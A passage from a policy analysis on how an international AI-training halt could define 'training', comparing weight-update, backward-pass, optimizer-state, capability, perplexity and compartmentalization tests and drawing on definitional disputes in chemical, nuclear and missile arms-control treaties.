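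The FLOP total probably overstates what the ten million phones could achieve. One hundred rounds change the shared weights only 100 times, compared with 3,000 for the Japanese Gboard model, and Daly and colleagues note that adding more phones to a round has diminishing returns. The example is also far from current practice. At the Japanese model's pace, a project with 6,500 phones per round and 10^13 FLOP per phone would need more than five years to reach 10^22 FLOP.

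### What this means for privacy

If the phones form one run, whoever operates the server should have to report it, because a phone's owner can't know the total and controls only whether to take part. Inspectors would then have no reason to examine individual phones.

The MIRI draft gives the inspectorate's staff supervised access to all the training data for a monitored run, and refusing access is grounds for denying the run. In the original form of federated learning, the company has no such data to hand over. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) explains that raw typing stays on each user's device. For two of its models, Google also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see the sum of the phones' updates but no single phone's contribution. Applied literally, the draft would prohibit large runs of this kind or force companies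 to collect people's messages so that foreign inspectors could read them.

Google's newer system could allow a better arrangement. A phone encrypts its data so that only listed programs, running inside protected hardware, can decrypt it, and Google publishes those programs in a public log. An inspector could therefore read the training code without reading anyone's messages, and an agreement could accept this in place of access to the data. However, operators can load some settings and data-processing steps privately when the program runs, so the agreement should require them to show those to inspectors. Daly and colleagues also acknowledge that current protected hardware has known security limitations.

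Private adapters are a harder problem under a complete halt, because inspectors would need fingerprints of the weights on billions of personal devices to confirm that no device was updating them. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable". A halt should exempt private adapters on consumer devices. About 670,000 phones would have to train for a year to use 10^22 FLOP between them, and because they share nothing with each other, each would gain only a slightly better keyboard.

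## Other tests: backward passes, optimizer state, capability change and bounded inputs

Most disputes about the weight-update test are about which numbers count as weights. Drafters could avoid that question by testing for something else, such as how a workload computes or what a system can do afterwards. Each alternative classifies some of the hard cases better than the weight-update test does and others worse.

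### The backward-pass test

Under the backward-pass test, a workload is training if and only if it runs a backward pass, whatever it then does with the gradients. Developers train almost all large models with backward passes, while answering a user's question needs only forward passes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses this difference in a system that lets customers check a provider's fine-tuning and inference. The system records and recomputes only forward passes for inference.

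The backward-pass test handles several awkward cases well. Making soft prompts, trained caches and LoRA adapters normally requires a backward pass, so it counts as training wherever the developer stores the result. Rounding or averaging weights doesn't require one, so a company could compress its models during a halt.

But people also compute gradients without training a model. Suppose a model's output is 2 × (input 1) + 0.1 × (input 2). Its gradients with respect to the two inputs are 2 and 0.1, so a small change in input 1 affects the output 20 times as much as the same change in input 2. Interpretability researchers, who study how models produce their outputs, use the same calculation to estimate which words in a prompt mattered most. The weights don't change, but the work would count as training under the backward-pass test, so a complete halt would prohibit research that helps people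 understand existing models. Drafters could add that the workload must use the gradients to change stored numbers, but they would then have to decide which stored numbers matter, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Training with forward passes alone

The opposite problem is that a developer can train a model without any backward pass. Zeroth-order methods estimate the gradient by changing the weights slightly and measuring the loss. James Spall described an efficient version in 1992, and in 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues adapted the idea to large language models in a method called MeZO. Each round has four steps:

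1. The program draws a random number for every weight. Together these numbers form a direction, z.
2. It moves the weights a small distance ε along z, runs a forward pass and records the loss.
3. It moves them the same distance the other way and records the loss again.
4. It estimates the slope from the two losses and changes the weights:

new w = w − η × [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / (2ε) × z

Here L is the loss and η is the learning rate. In the toy model, w is 2, the input is 3 and the correct answer is 9. With z = 1 and ε = 0.1, the program tries w = 2.1, which gives a loss of 7.29, and w = 1.9, which gives 10.89. The slope is (7.29 − 10.89) / 0.2 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, w moves to 2.18, the same value that the backward pass gave.

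The estimate is much rougher when there are many weights. If the true gradient for two weights is (−18, 0) and z happens to be (1, 1), the method raises both weights by 0.18, although changing the second one does nothing. Such errors average out only over many rounds, so researchers had expected the method to be too slow to be practical for large models.

Malladi and colleagues found that MeZO, which fine-tunes a model without backward passes, came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks using a model with 13 billion weights. MeZO needs no more memory than inference. One A100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory could train a model with 30 billion weights using MeZO, but only one with 2.7 billion using backward passes.

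Evolution strategies test many random changes in each round. A simple version is

new w = w + α × average of [(score − average score) × change]

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose three copies of the toy model change w by +0.2, 0 and −0.2, and each copy's score is its squared error with a minus sign. The scores are −5.76, −9 and −12.96, with an average of −9.24. Multiplying each copy's lead or deficit by its change and averaging gives 0.48. With α = 0.5, w rises from 2 to 2.24.

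In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion weights. With only 30 copies of the model per round, it beat two standard reinforcement learning methods on an arithmetic puzzle. Later that year, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues introduced EGGROLL, which gives each copy a low-rank change, much like a LoRA adapter, so that a chip can process many copies together. It ran at up to 91 percent of the speed of pure inference. In 2026, Kulkarni and colleagues searched for tiny adapters by trial and error, also running the language model only forward.

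Most of this evidence concerns fine-tuning or small models, so backward passes may still be the only practical way to pre-train a very large model. But a developer with an existing model would want to post-train it during a halt, and the backward-pass test would miss some post-training. The MIRI clause avoids this problem because it does not require gradients.

### The optimizer-state test

A drafter might define training as any workload that carries optimizer state from one update to the next. Inference doesn't use optimizer state, so finding it in use is strong evidence of training. Its size also makes it easy to detect. Adam stores two numbers per weight, which at four bytes each take up 64 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights.

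Their absence proves little, because plain gradient descent, the toy model's simple optimizer, keeps no optimizer state. MeZO does not need any either.

Martin Marek and colleagues showed in 2025 that plain gradient descent can train language models stably with small batches, even of a single sequence. Until recently, a drafter could have replied that nobody trains language models this way, because plain gradient descent did far worse than Adam. Marek and colleagues found that this result depends heavily on the batch size, which is the number of examples averaged for each update. They explain, roughly, that small batches allow many small steps, while a large batch means fewer, bigger steps that have to be chosen more carefully.

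Very small batches can leave a chip waiting for data, because it has to read all the weights from memory for every update, so developers may well keep using Adam. Still, it would be odd if the same model, trained on the same text, became legal because the developer changed the optimizer.

"Optimizer state" is also hard to define. Kulkarni and colleagues' search keeps a statistical model of earlier scores, and GEPA keeps a pool of earlier prompts. Both carry information from one attempt to the next, much as a running average does. A definition broad enough to include the search would probably include GEPA, which never changes a weight. The definition would also have to require the workload to update the optimizer state, because otherwise storing an old checkpoint would count as training.

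### The capability-change test

Under a capability-change test, a workload is training if the system does better afterwards on an agreed set of tests, by more than a margin δ:

score after − score before > δ

A capability-change test comes closest to the purpose of most agreements. It would apply however the developer achieved the gain, so it would cover a much better harness or a merged model with new skills, and it would exempt ordinary compression.

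Measuring the gain is harder. If a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent tests of this kind is about 7 points, so a gain has to reach roughly 14 points to be statistically significant. Detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 4,800 questions per test, or fewer if both versions of the model answer the same questions.

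Capability scores remain uncertain even when they combine many benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an ECI score of 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. Epoch estimates that the best score rises by 16.6 points a year, so this 6.8-point range covers about five months of progress.

Tests also become less able to measure improvement as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93 percent. A much stronger model could therefore beat GPT-4.1 by only about 3 points, and a rule that requires a 5-point gain would never count its training.

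The drafters would also have to choose what to test. If inspectors test the whole system, a hospital that writes better instructions for its chatbot would count as having trained a model. If they test only the model, with a standard harness, they miss gains from the harness and may also underrate the model, as happened with the original harness in the *Blow Out* example.

The main objection to the capability-change test is that a developer would learn whether a run needed approval only after making the model. A run that failed would not count as training at all. Scher and colleagues limit computation instead, because nobody can reliably predict capabilities before training, while a developer can calculate a run's FLOP in advance and know whether it needs approval.

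Computation is a loose proxy, however. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures from Anthropic, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. These models include some that advanced the frontier. A threshold like the one in California's SB 53 could miss them unless later training pushed their totals over it. The MIRI draft's prohibition starts lower, at 10^24 FLOP.

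### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed limiting capability directly. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI calls the "closest approximation of model IQ".

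Perplexity comes from the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens that actually follow in a text:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, so this measure should track progress whatever the technique.

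A perplexity limit caps how well a model may predict text but does not define training, so developers could train freely as long as their models predicted no better than the limit allows. Drafters of a halt could set the limit at the perplexity of the best existing model. Quantization would then be legal without an exemption, since it normally makes prediction slightly worse.

The proposal partly answers Scher and colleagues' objection about prediction. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers can use the loss (here another name for log-perplexity) to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But they cannot tell from a forecast of the loss which skills the model will have. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but admits not knowing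 what they will be.

Per-token averages are not directly comparable between developers, because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln(probability) summing to 140 over all its tokens. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens averages 1.4 per token, and one that splits it into 140 averages 1.0. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that a simple comparison would be misleading because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of texts for all the companies.

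Kaplan's objections are more serious. The measure covers only pre-training, so it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

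Longer trends support the objection. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Much of the progress in that period came from post-training.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit by comparing 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 ECI points a year, while the best open-weight models gained 13.3. A limit would therefore leave at least about half the rate of progress, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. The estimate also might not hold once a limit gave every developer a reason to concentrate on post-training.

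Kaplan expects that shift and considers it dangerous, because reinforcement learning may be more likely to teach models unintended behavior. Kaplan also argues that developers could worsen a model's loss without making it weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

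Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit, alongside other measures, because it would slow development and companies could improve it over time. They also want restrictions on pre-training research, since developers could otherwise save up better methods and advance quickly once the limit ended. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Constantin points out that OpenAI has not specified where the first limit should be or who would check it.

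In a treaty, perplexity would work better as an extra condition than as a replacement for the weight-update test. The weight-update test covers reinforcement learning, which a perplexity limit mostly misses, but neither covers improvements to a model's harness.

### Compartmentalization

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, classify workloads by the information each output depends on. A workload is compartmentalized if someone can divide what it produces into small, separate outputs and reproduce each one from a fixed model, a small input and a small amount of computation. Reuter and colleagues argue that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot have it.

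At two bytes per token, a prompt of 1 million tokens is about 2 megabytes of input. One of the paper's authors compares this with a training run on 1 trillion tokens. Reproducing that run's final weights in one go would require a million times as much data as processing the prompt, and about three million times as much computation if the models were the same size.

Dividing the run into small steps makes the input to each step very large, because each step starts from the weights and optimizer state that the previous step left behind. Those numbers count as input because they are not part of the fixed model. For Kimi K3, the author estimates this training state at 10 to 20 terabytes. The model's 2.8 trillion weights take 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and Adam's two averages take another 11.2 terabytes at the same precision. The total of 16.8 terabytes is about 8 million times the size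 of the prompt.

An ordinary KV cache doesn't cause this problem. For the 80-layer model described earlier, the cache for a 10,000-token document takes up about 3.3 gigabytes, but a computer can rebuild it from 20 kilobytes of text. Nobody has to decide whether a cache or a fast-weight matrix belongs to W. Inspectors also wouldn't need to see the weights or the code, which is a large advantage when the governments involved are rivals.

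Adapters show where the property stops working as a definition of training. A finished adapter can join the fixed model once the developer registers it, so using it is unproblematic. Whether training it counts depends on its size. This table assumes a limit of 2 megabytes and two bytes per number:

| Trained numbers | Size | Size with Adam's averages | One training step fits in 2 MB? |
|---|---|---|---|
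| TinyLoRA, 13 numbers | 26 bytes | 78 bytes | Yes |
| Steering vectors for 32 layers | 0.26 MB | 0.79 MB | Yes |
| Soft prompt, 100 tokens | 0.82 MB | 2.5 MB | No |
| LoRA adapter for GPT-3 | 35 MB | 105 MB | No |
| Trained cache, 1,000 tokens | 131 MB | 393 MB | No |

TinyLoRA and trained steering vectors produced large gains in mathematics, but their training would pass the test. Reuter and colleagues set out to rule out frontier training runs, so this is not a failure by their own standard. However, a complete halt on all training could not use the property as its only test. The gap would be less of a problem for the MIRI draft, which leaves small runs unregulated anyway.

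Most systems that learn by writing notes would stay under the input limit and remain legal, since a playbook of 86,000 tokens takes about 170 kilobytes. An agent that reread 100 million tokens of old work before each answer would need 200 megabytes, so its operator would have to shorten the notes. Video is harder to accommodate because a stream of 1 megabyte per second reaches the limit in two seconds. Inspectors would need to set a higher limit for video, which would also leave more room for training.

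Test-time training fits the property well. If the system starts each request from registered weights, the input is only the problem, and whether the request passes depends on the limit on computation. Reading 1 million tokens with an 8-billion-weight model takes 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, and one ARC puzzle took up to 1.3 × 10^17, about eight times as much. With a limit of 10^20 FLOP per output, the puzzle would pass and AlphaProof's largest runs would not. The agreement would need no separate persistence test, because any weight change that survived a request would count as input to the next one.

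Inspectors would also have to define "reproduce". Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can matter. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00 both times, but adding the two 0.004s together first gives 1.01. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists this among the obstacles to repeating inference exactly. Another is that some models process a request differently depending on which other requests share its batch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that exact repetition is possible on NVIDIA chips, without slowing them down, if the operator records details such as the exact weights and how the work was split among chips. The result does not cover software that uses certain operations whose order can vary. An agreement could require such records or set a tolerance for small differences.

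### The tests compared

"Yes" in the table means the test counts the workload as training. The weight-update column uses the bare rule and covers workloads that write new weight files. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the developer trains with backward passes and Adam. The capability column assumes that training succeeds and that the tests cover the whole system and are precise enough to detect a real gain. For compartmentalization, "yes" means the workload lacks the property, and "depends" usually means the answer varies with the size of the job and the limits in the agreement.

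| Workload | Weight update | Backward pass | Optimizer state | Capability change | Compartmentalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a large model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same with plain gradient descent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning with MeZO | Yes | No | No | Yes | Depends |
| Training an unmerged adapter | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Training a cache | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends |
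| Plain rounding of weights | Yes | No | No | No | Depends |
| Merging with a fixed recipe | Yes | No | No | Depends | Depends |
| Installing a generated adapter | Depends | No | No | Depends | No |
| Searching for a better text prompt | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Computing gradients for interpretability | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Test-time training, then a reset | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends |
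| Reading text with linear attention | Depends | No | No | No | No |
| Nightly updates of a deployed chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes |
| Training a large advertising model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes |

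## How arms control treaties define restricted activities

Every test for training misclassifies some workloads, so the drafters of an AI agreement would have to work with an imperfect definition. Negotiators of weapons treaties had the same problem, because factories need poisonous chemicals, air forces fly tankers built on bomber designs, and an air-defense missile can look much like one that shoots down nuclear warheads. Several treaties left a key term vague, and governments argued about its meaning for years.

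### Chemical weapons: purpose and a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts toxic chemicals according to their purpose because many have legitimate uses. Article II counts them as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. The types and quantities must also fit the purpose. A laboratory can plausibly keep a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but it would not need 100 tonnes. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that chlorine, which has many ordinary uses, becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to harm people.

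The Chemical Weapons Convention lists particular chemicals for declaration and inspection in three schedules. An unlisted poison still counts as a weapon if someone intends it as one. The convention also has numerical exemptions. For example, a plant that can make less than 1 tonne of a restricted chemical a year does not count as a weapons production facility.

The schedules went out of date. According to Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, they did not change from April 1997 to June 2020. Meanwhile, open publications alleged that Soviet scientists had worked on novichoks, nerve agents more toxic than the listed ones. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. The United Kingdom blamed Russia, which denied it. The attack broke the general rule, which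 does not depend on the schedules, but the strict declaration requirements for Schedule 1 did not yet apply to novichoks.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed to list them. Under *Article XV* of the convention, changing an annex is easier than amending the main text, which requires a special conference that meets only if a third of the parties support it. The OPCW's executive council backed the proposal, and member states then had 90 days to object, according to The Defense Post. Russia objected at first. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia agreed once the others accepted its own proposal to add more chemicals. The parties adopted both proposals in November 2019, and Costanzi Research gives June 7, 2020, 27 months after the attack, as the date they took effect.

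Kelle concludes that lists are inherently limited as a way to implement a general prohibition, and suggests that the parties reaffirm the rule about purpose. An AI agreement could likewise combine a general rule covering optimized numbers that affect a model's output with an annex naming formats that certainly count, such as adapters, soft prompts and trained caches. Developers could look up the common cases, and a new format would not be legal merely because the annex didn't list it.

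The rule about purpose is harder to copy for AI training. A stockpile's size is evidence of its purpose, but 10^21 FLOP of fine-tuning looks much the same whether the developer wants the model to be more polite or better at cyberattacks. The convention's procedure is also far too slow for software. At one update every five hours, Cursor's coding model could go through almost 4,000 versions in 27 months.

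### Nuclear tests: a ban with no definition

The basic obligation of the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (Scheinman, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*). The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. *The CTBT and Zero Yield* (Dorsey, 2010), a presentation from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, notes that the words "zero", "yield" and "threshold" do not appear in the treaty.

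An earlier treaty used a numerical limit instead. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1976 to apply the same limit to peaceful explosions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. When negotiators later worked on a complete ban, they disagreed about how small an explosion had to be to remain allowed. The United States would have allowed four or five pounds of TNT, while Russia and France wanted 10 to 200 tons, according to an oral history from ADST (2016), an American association of diplomats. The largest of these figures is roughly 100,000 times the smallest. *Unfinished Business*, UNIDIR's history of the talks, dates the breakthrough to 1995, when the United States and France committed to a limit of zero.

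Even the CTBT's zero-yield standard needs interpreting. When an atom in a piece of plutonium splits, it can cause others to split. If each split causes 0.9 more on average, 1,000 initial splits lead to a total of about 10,000 and the reaction dies out. If each causes more than one, the reaction grows. The United States draws the line at a self-sustaining reaction, so it considers "subcritical" experiments legal even though they can release a little nuclear energy. Evans likewise notes in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT* that the treaty does not cover subcritical tests or computer simulations.

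The argument continued after the treaty was signed. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to zero yield, which Russia denied. Inspectors can't visit a test site to check, because on-site inspections begin only when the treaty enters into force, and it still has not (Arms Control Association, 2025).

A complete halt on AI training would resemble this treaty in that even a total ban must define what it bans. The halt would have to specify whether rounding a weight or updating a linear-attention matrix counts as training. For the treaty, physics provides a natural place to draw the line, between a reaction that dies out and one that grows. No similar line separates remembering from training, since the delta rule does both with the same arithmetic.

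The MIRI draft is closer to the 1974 treaty, whose 150-kiloton cap Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their FLOP limits. They argue that numbers prevent disputes about the meaning of words, but this is only partly true of FLOP. An explosion's yield is a physical quantity, while the size of a training run depends on whether the agreement counts generated outputs, discarded updates and the training of parent models.

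### Missile defenses: "tested in an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against strategic missiles, roughly those that could reach the other country. It did not limit defenses against aircraft or shorter-range missiles, but it prohibited giving those defenses the ability to stop strategic missiles or testing them "in an ABM mode". The treaty defined neither "strategic ballistic missile" nor "in an ABM mode", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*.

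The United States published its own definition when it signed. An interceptor would count if, for example, someone tested it against a target that flew like a strategic missile. American officials also used a rule of thumb called the Foster Box. A test against a target faster than 2 kilometers per second, or an interception above 40 kilometers, triggered a legal review but was not automatically a violation.

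The American and Soviet governments agreed on a definition of testing "in an ABM mode" in 1978 and kept it secret. Under its public companion, *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978), a radar was not being tested in an ABM mode merely because a strategic missile passed through its field of view. Radars used only as test instruments were also exempt, though the most powerful phased-array ones had to stay at agreed test ranges. Unclear cases went to the Standing Consultative Commission, where delegations from the two countries met regularly. The commission could not impose sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), but it kept producing clarifications, including one on the ABM Treaty in June 1985.

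The Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'* reported that clarification as a routine result of the commission's spring session. A much larger dispute began a few months later. The treaty described an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In an attached statement, which NTI summarizes, the parties agreed to discuss limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative aimed to develop such systems, some of them in space.

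In October 1985, the Reagan administration announced a broad reading of the treaty. On this reading, the bans on developing and testing space-based systems applied only to 1972 technology, so the United States could test a laser in orbit and would have to negotiate only before deploying it. On the narrow reading, the three components were just examples, and the bans covered any technology. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* called the broad reading "if anything, more reasonable" and complained that the narrow one prevented realistic tests of space-based interceptors.

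The commission did not settle this. The administration said it would follow the narrow reading in practice for the time being, and Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond it. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

By then the United States was developing defenses against theater missiles, which are meant for regional wars. China had a theater missile with a range of 3,500 kilometers, but in 1972 the parties had treated a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometers as strategic. A defense against the Chinese missile might therefore have fallen under the treaty. The United States wanted to classify defenses by what they had demonstrated in tests, while Russia wanted to classify them by what they might be able to do.

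After about four years of talks, the United States and Russia agreed in 1997 not to test theater missile defenses against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometers per second or had ranges above 3,500 kilometers. A system that met this condition was automatically outside the limits of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty if its interceptor flew no faster than 3 kilometers per second. For faster interceptors, each country still had to judge for itself whether the system complied, though both agreed not to base any in space. The agreements never entered into force, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

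The 1997 approach would suit AI well. An agreement could automatically classify a workload as inference if every request starts from registered weights and stays under a set number of FLOP, and reserve closer review for the remaining cases. The FLOP limit would need more frequent revision than a limit based on missile speed, because better algorithms keep raising what developers can achieve with 10^24 FLOP, while a missile needs about the same speed to cross an ocean as it did in 1972.

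The 1985 dispute shows the risk of defining a term by example. If an agreement defined weights by describing current models, a developer with a new design could argue that the agreement covered only the technology of its day. The drafters should state that the examples are not exhaustive and that the rule also applies to later designs.

### Bombers and modified missiles

At least one definition in SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), covers future technology. The treaty limited missiles whose warheads could hit separate targets. Its definition of these missiles describes the existing aiming devices and then adds "other devices which may be developed in the future".

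The treaty also distinguished heavy bombers from similar aircraft. It named the existing types, such as the American B-52 and the Soviet Tupolev-95, and counted every aircraft of those types as a bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a bomber's job. The lack of a bomb bay might have qualified. The other side had to be able to see the differences by satellite or similar means. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers and agreed to give them such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

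Some aircraft didn't fit the scheme. The parties exempted by name the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter derived from the Tupolev-95. They never agreed whether the Soviet Backfire was a heavy bomber. Instead, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev confirmed in writing that production would not exceed 30 a year, according to a document from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1979).

Each side could also introduce one new type of light intercontinental missile, so the treaty had to define "new". A missile was new if it differed from all those flight-tested by May 1, 1979 in its number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight it could deliver). A missile 20 meters long could grow to 21 meters without counting as new. Because the comparison was always with the 1979 missiles, neither side could get around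 the limit by adding 4 percent in each of five versions, which would make a missile 22 percent longer.

Even this precise rule led to a dispute. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of building a second new type of missile, the SS-25, which Moscow described as a permitted modernization of the older SS-13. The two countries disagreed about the older missile's throw-weight, and so about whether the change exceeded 5 percent. Neither country ratified SALT II, although both observed it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

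The bomber rule is a presumption that the owner can rebut, and the same approach would work for training. Inspectors could presume that any workload with a backward pass is training unless the operator shows that the gradients changed no stored numbers. Interpretability researchers could show this by running registered code and checking afterwards that the weights' fingerprints still match.

The 5 percent rule cannot be applied to models, because no measurement of a model corresponds to a missile's length or weight. Training 13 parameters greatly improved one model's performance in mathematics, while merging an adapter can alter billions of weights without changing the model's behavior. The fixed date of comparison can be applied, and drift bounds for continually updated models need one for the same reason.

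### When cruise missiles came to include drones

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. *Shifting military technology and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear treaty* (2018) quotes the treaty's definition of a cruise missile as an unpiloted, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by "aerodynamic lift over most of its flight path". The ban covered cruise missiles that carried weapons.

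The definition described cruise missiles well in 1987. In 2001 the United States first fired a missile from a Predator drone, which is also unmanned, self-propelled and winged. Russia's foreign ministry later complained that American armed drones "fall into the category of ground-based cruise missiles", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Shrugs Off U.S. Accusations of Nuclear Treaty Violation*. Carnegie Endowment (2018) identifies the drones as the Reaper and the Avenger. American officials answered that a drone is a reusable aircraft. Russia's reading fits the text better, since the definition does not mention whether the vehicle comes back, but the American reading fits what the negotiators probably had in mind.

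SALT II had come close to dealing with this. It did not count unarmed pilotless aircraft as cruise missiles if they looked different from the outside, and it prohibited converting them into long-range cruise missiles. But it had no rule for a pilotless aircraft that carries weapons and returns.

The parties to the INF Treaty never resolved the question. SIPRI's *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control* describes their additional dispute over American launchers in Romania, which Russia argued could fire banned cruise missiles. The dispute that ended the treaty was over a Russian missile that the US State Department found met the treaty's definition of a banned missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States withdrew in 2019.

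The MIRI draft's definition of parameters has the same weakness as the INF Treaty's definition of a cruise missile. It describes how a thing works so broadly that it also covers things the drafters did not have in mind, such as a KV cache. A few express exclusions would help. The INF negotiators could have excluded vehicles designed to land and fly again, had they foreseen them. An AI agreement could exclude text prompts and any cache that a computer can rebuild from text.

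### Why software is harder

Armed drones took 14 years to make the INF Treaty's definition awkward to apply, but AI developers can produce an awkward case in months. *Doc-to-LoRA*, which turns a document into an adapter in a fifth of a second, came out the year after the MIRI draft.

Missiles are also easy to count. SALT II capped missile launchers and heavy bombers at a combined 2,400 for each side, and a country that wanted another had to build it. A limit on the number of AI models would mean little, because anyone with a model's weights can copy them in minutes. Chips are more like missiles, since they are physical objects that take a long time to make, and this is a good reason to set numerical limits on chips and the computation they perform.

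SALT II also counted launchers by type. If one launcher had tested a missile with several independently aimed warheads, the treaty counted every launcher of that type as if it carried such missiles. This kind of rule works when a machine's design limits what it can do. The same AI chip can both run a model and train one, so counting every chip of a type that has ever trained a model would put most data centers under the ban.

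### Devices for uncertain definitions

Some of the treaties' drafting devices still carry over:

| Device | Treaty example | Possible use in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Broad rule with listed exemptions | Toxic chemicals are weapons unless the purpose is permitted | Optimizing stored numbers is training, except for listed cases such as compression |
| Numerical rule | Targets no faster than 5 km per second | A cap in FLOP on updates that the system discards after a request |
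| Rebuttable presumption | Aircraft of a bomber type count unless visible differences show otherwise | A backward pass counts as training unless the operator shows that no stored numbers changed |
| Technical annex | Schedules of chemicals | A list of covered formats, such as adapters and trained caches |
| Standing body | The Standing Consultative Commission | Rulings on new model designs |

The agreement should start with a broad restriction and then list exemptions. If it listed only prohibited activities, any dangerous activity the drafters overlooked would be legal, whereas an overlooked exemption leaves a harmless activity restricted until someone adds the exemption. Because a broad rule burdens ordinary users, it also needs to exempt everyday software and anything below a minimum size.

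A presumption is fair only if an innocent operator can easily rebut it. The MIRI draft presumes that unauthorized development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, and it has no provision for rebuttal. A university that misunderstood the FLOP rules would have no formal way to show that it was only training a weather model.

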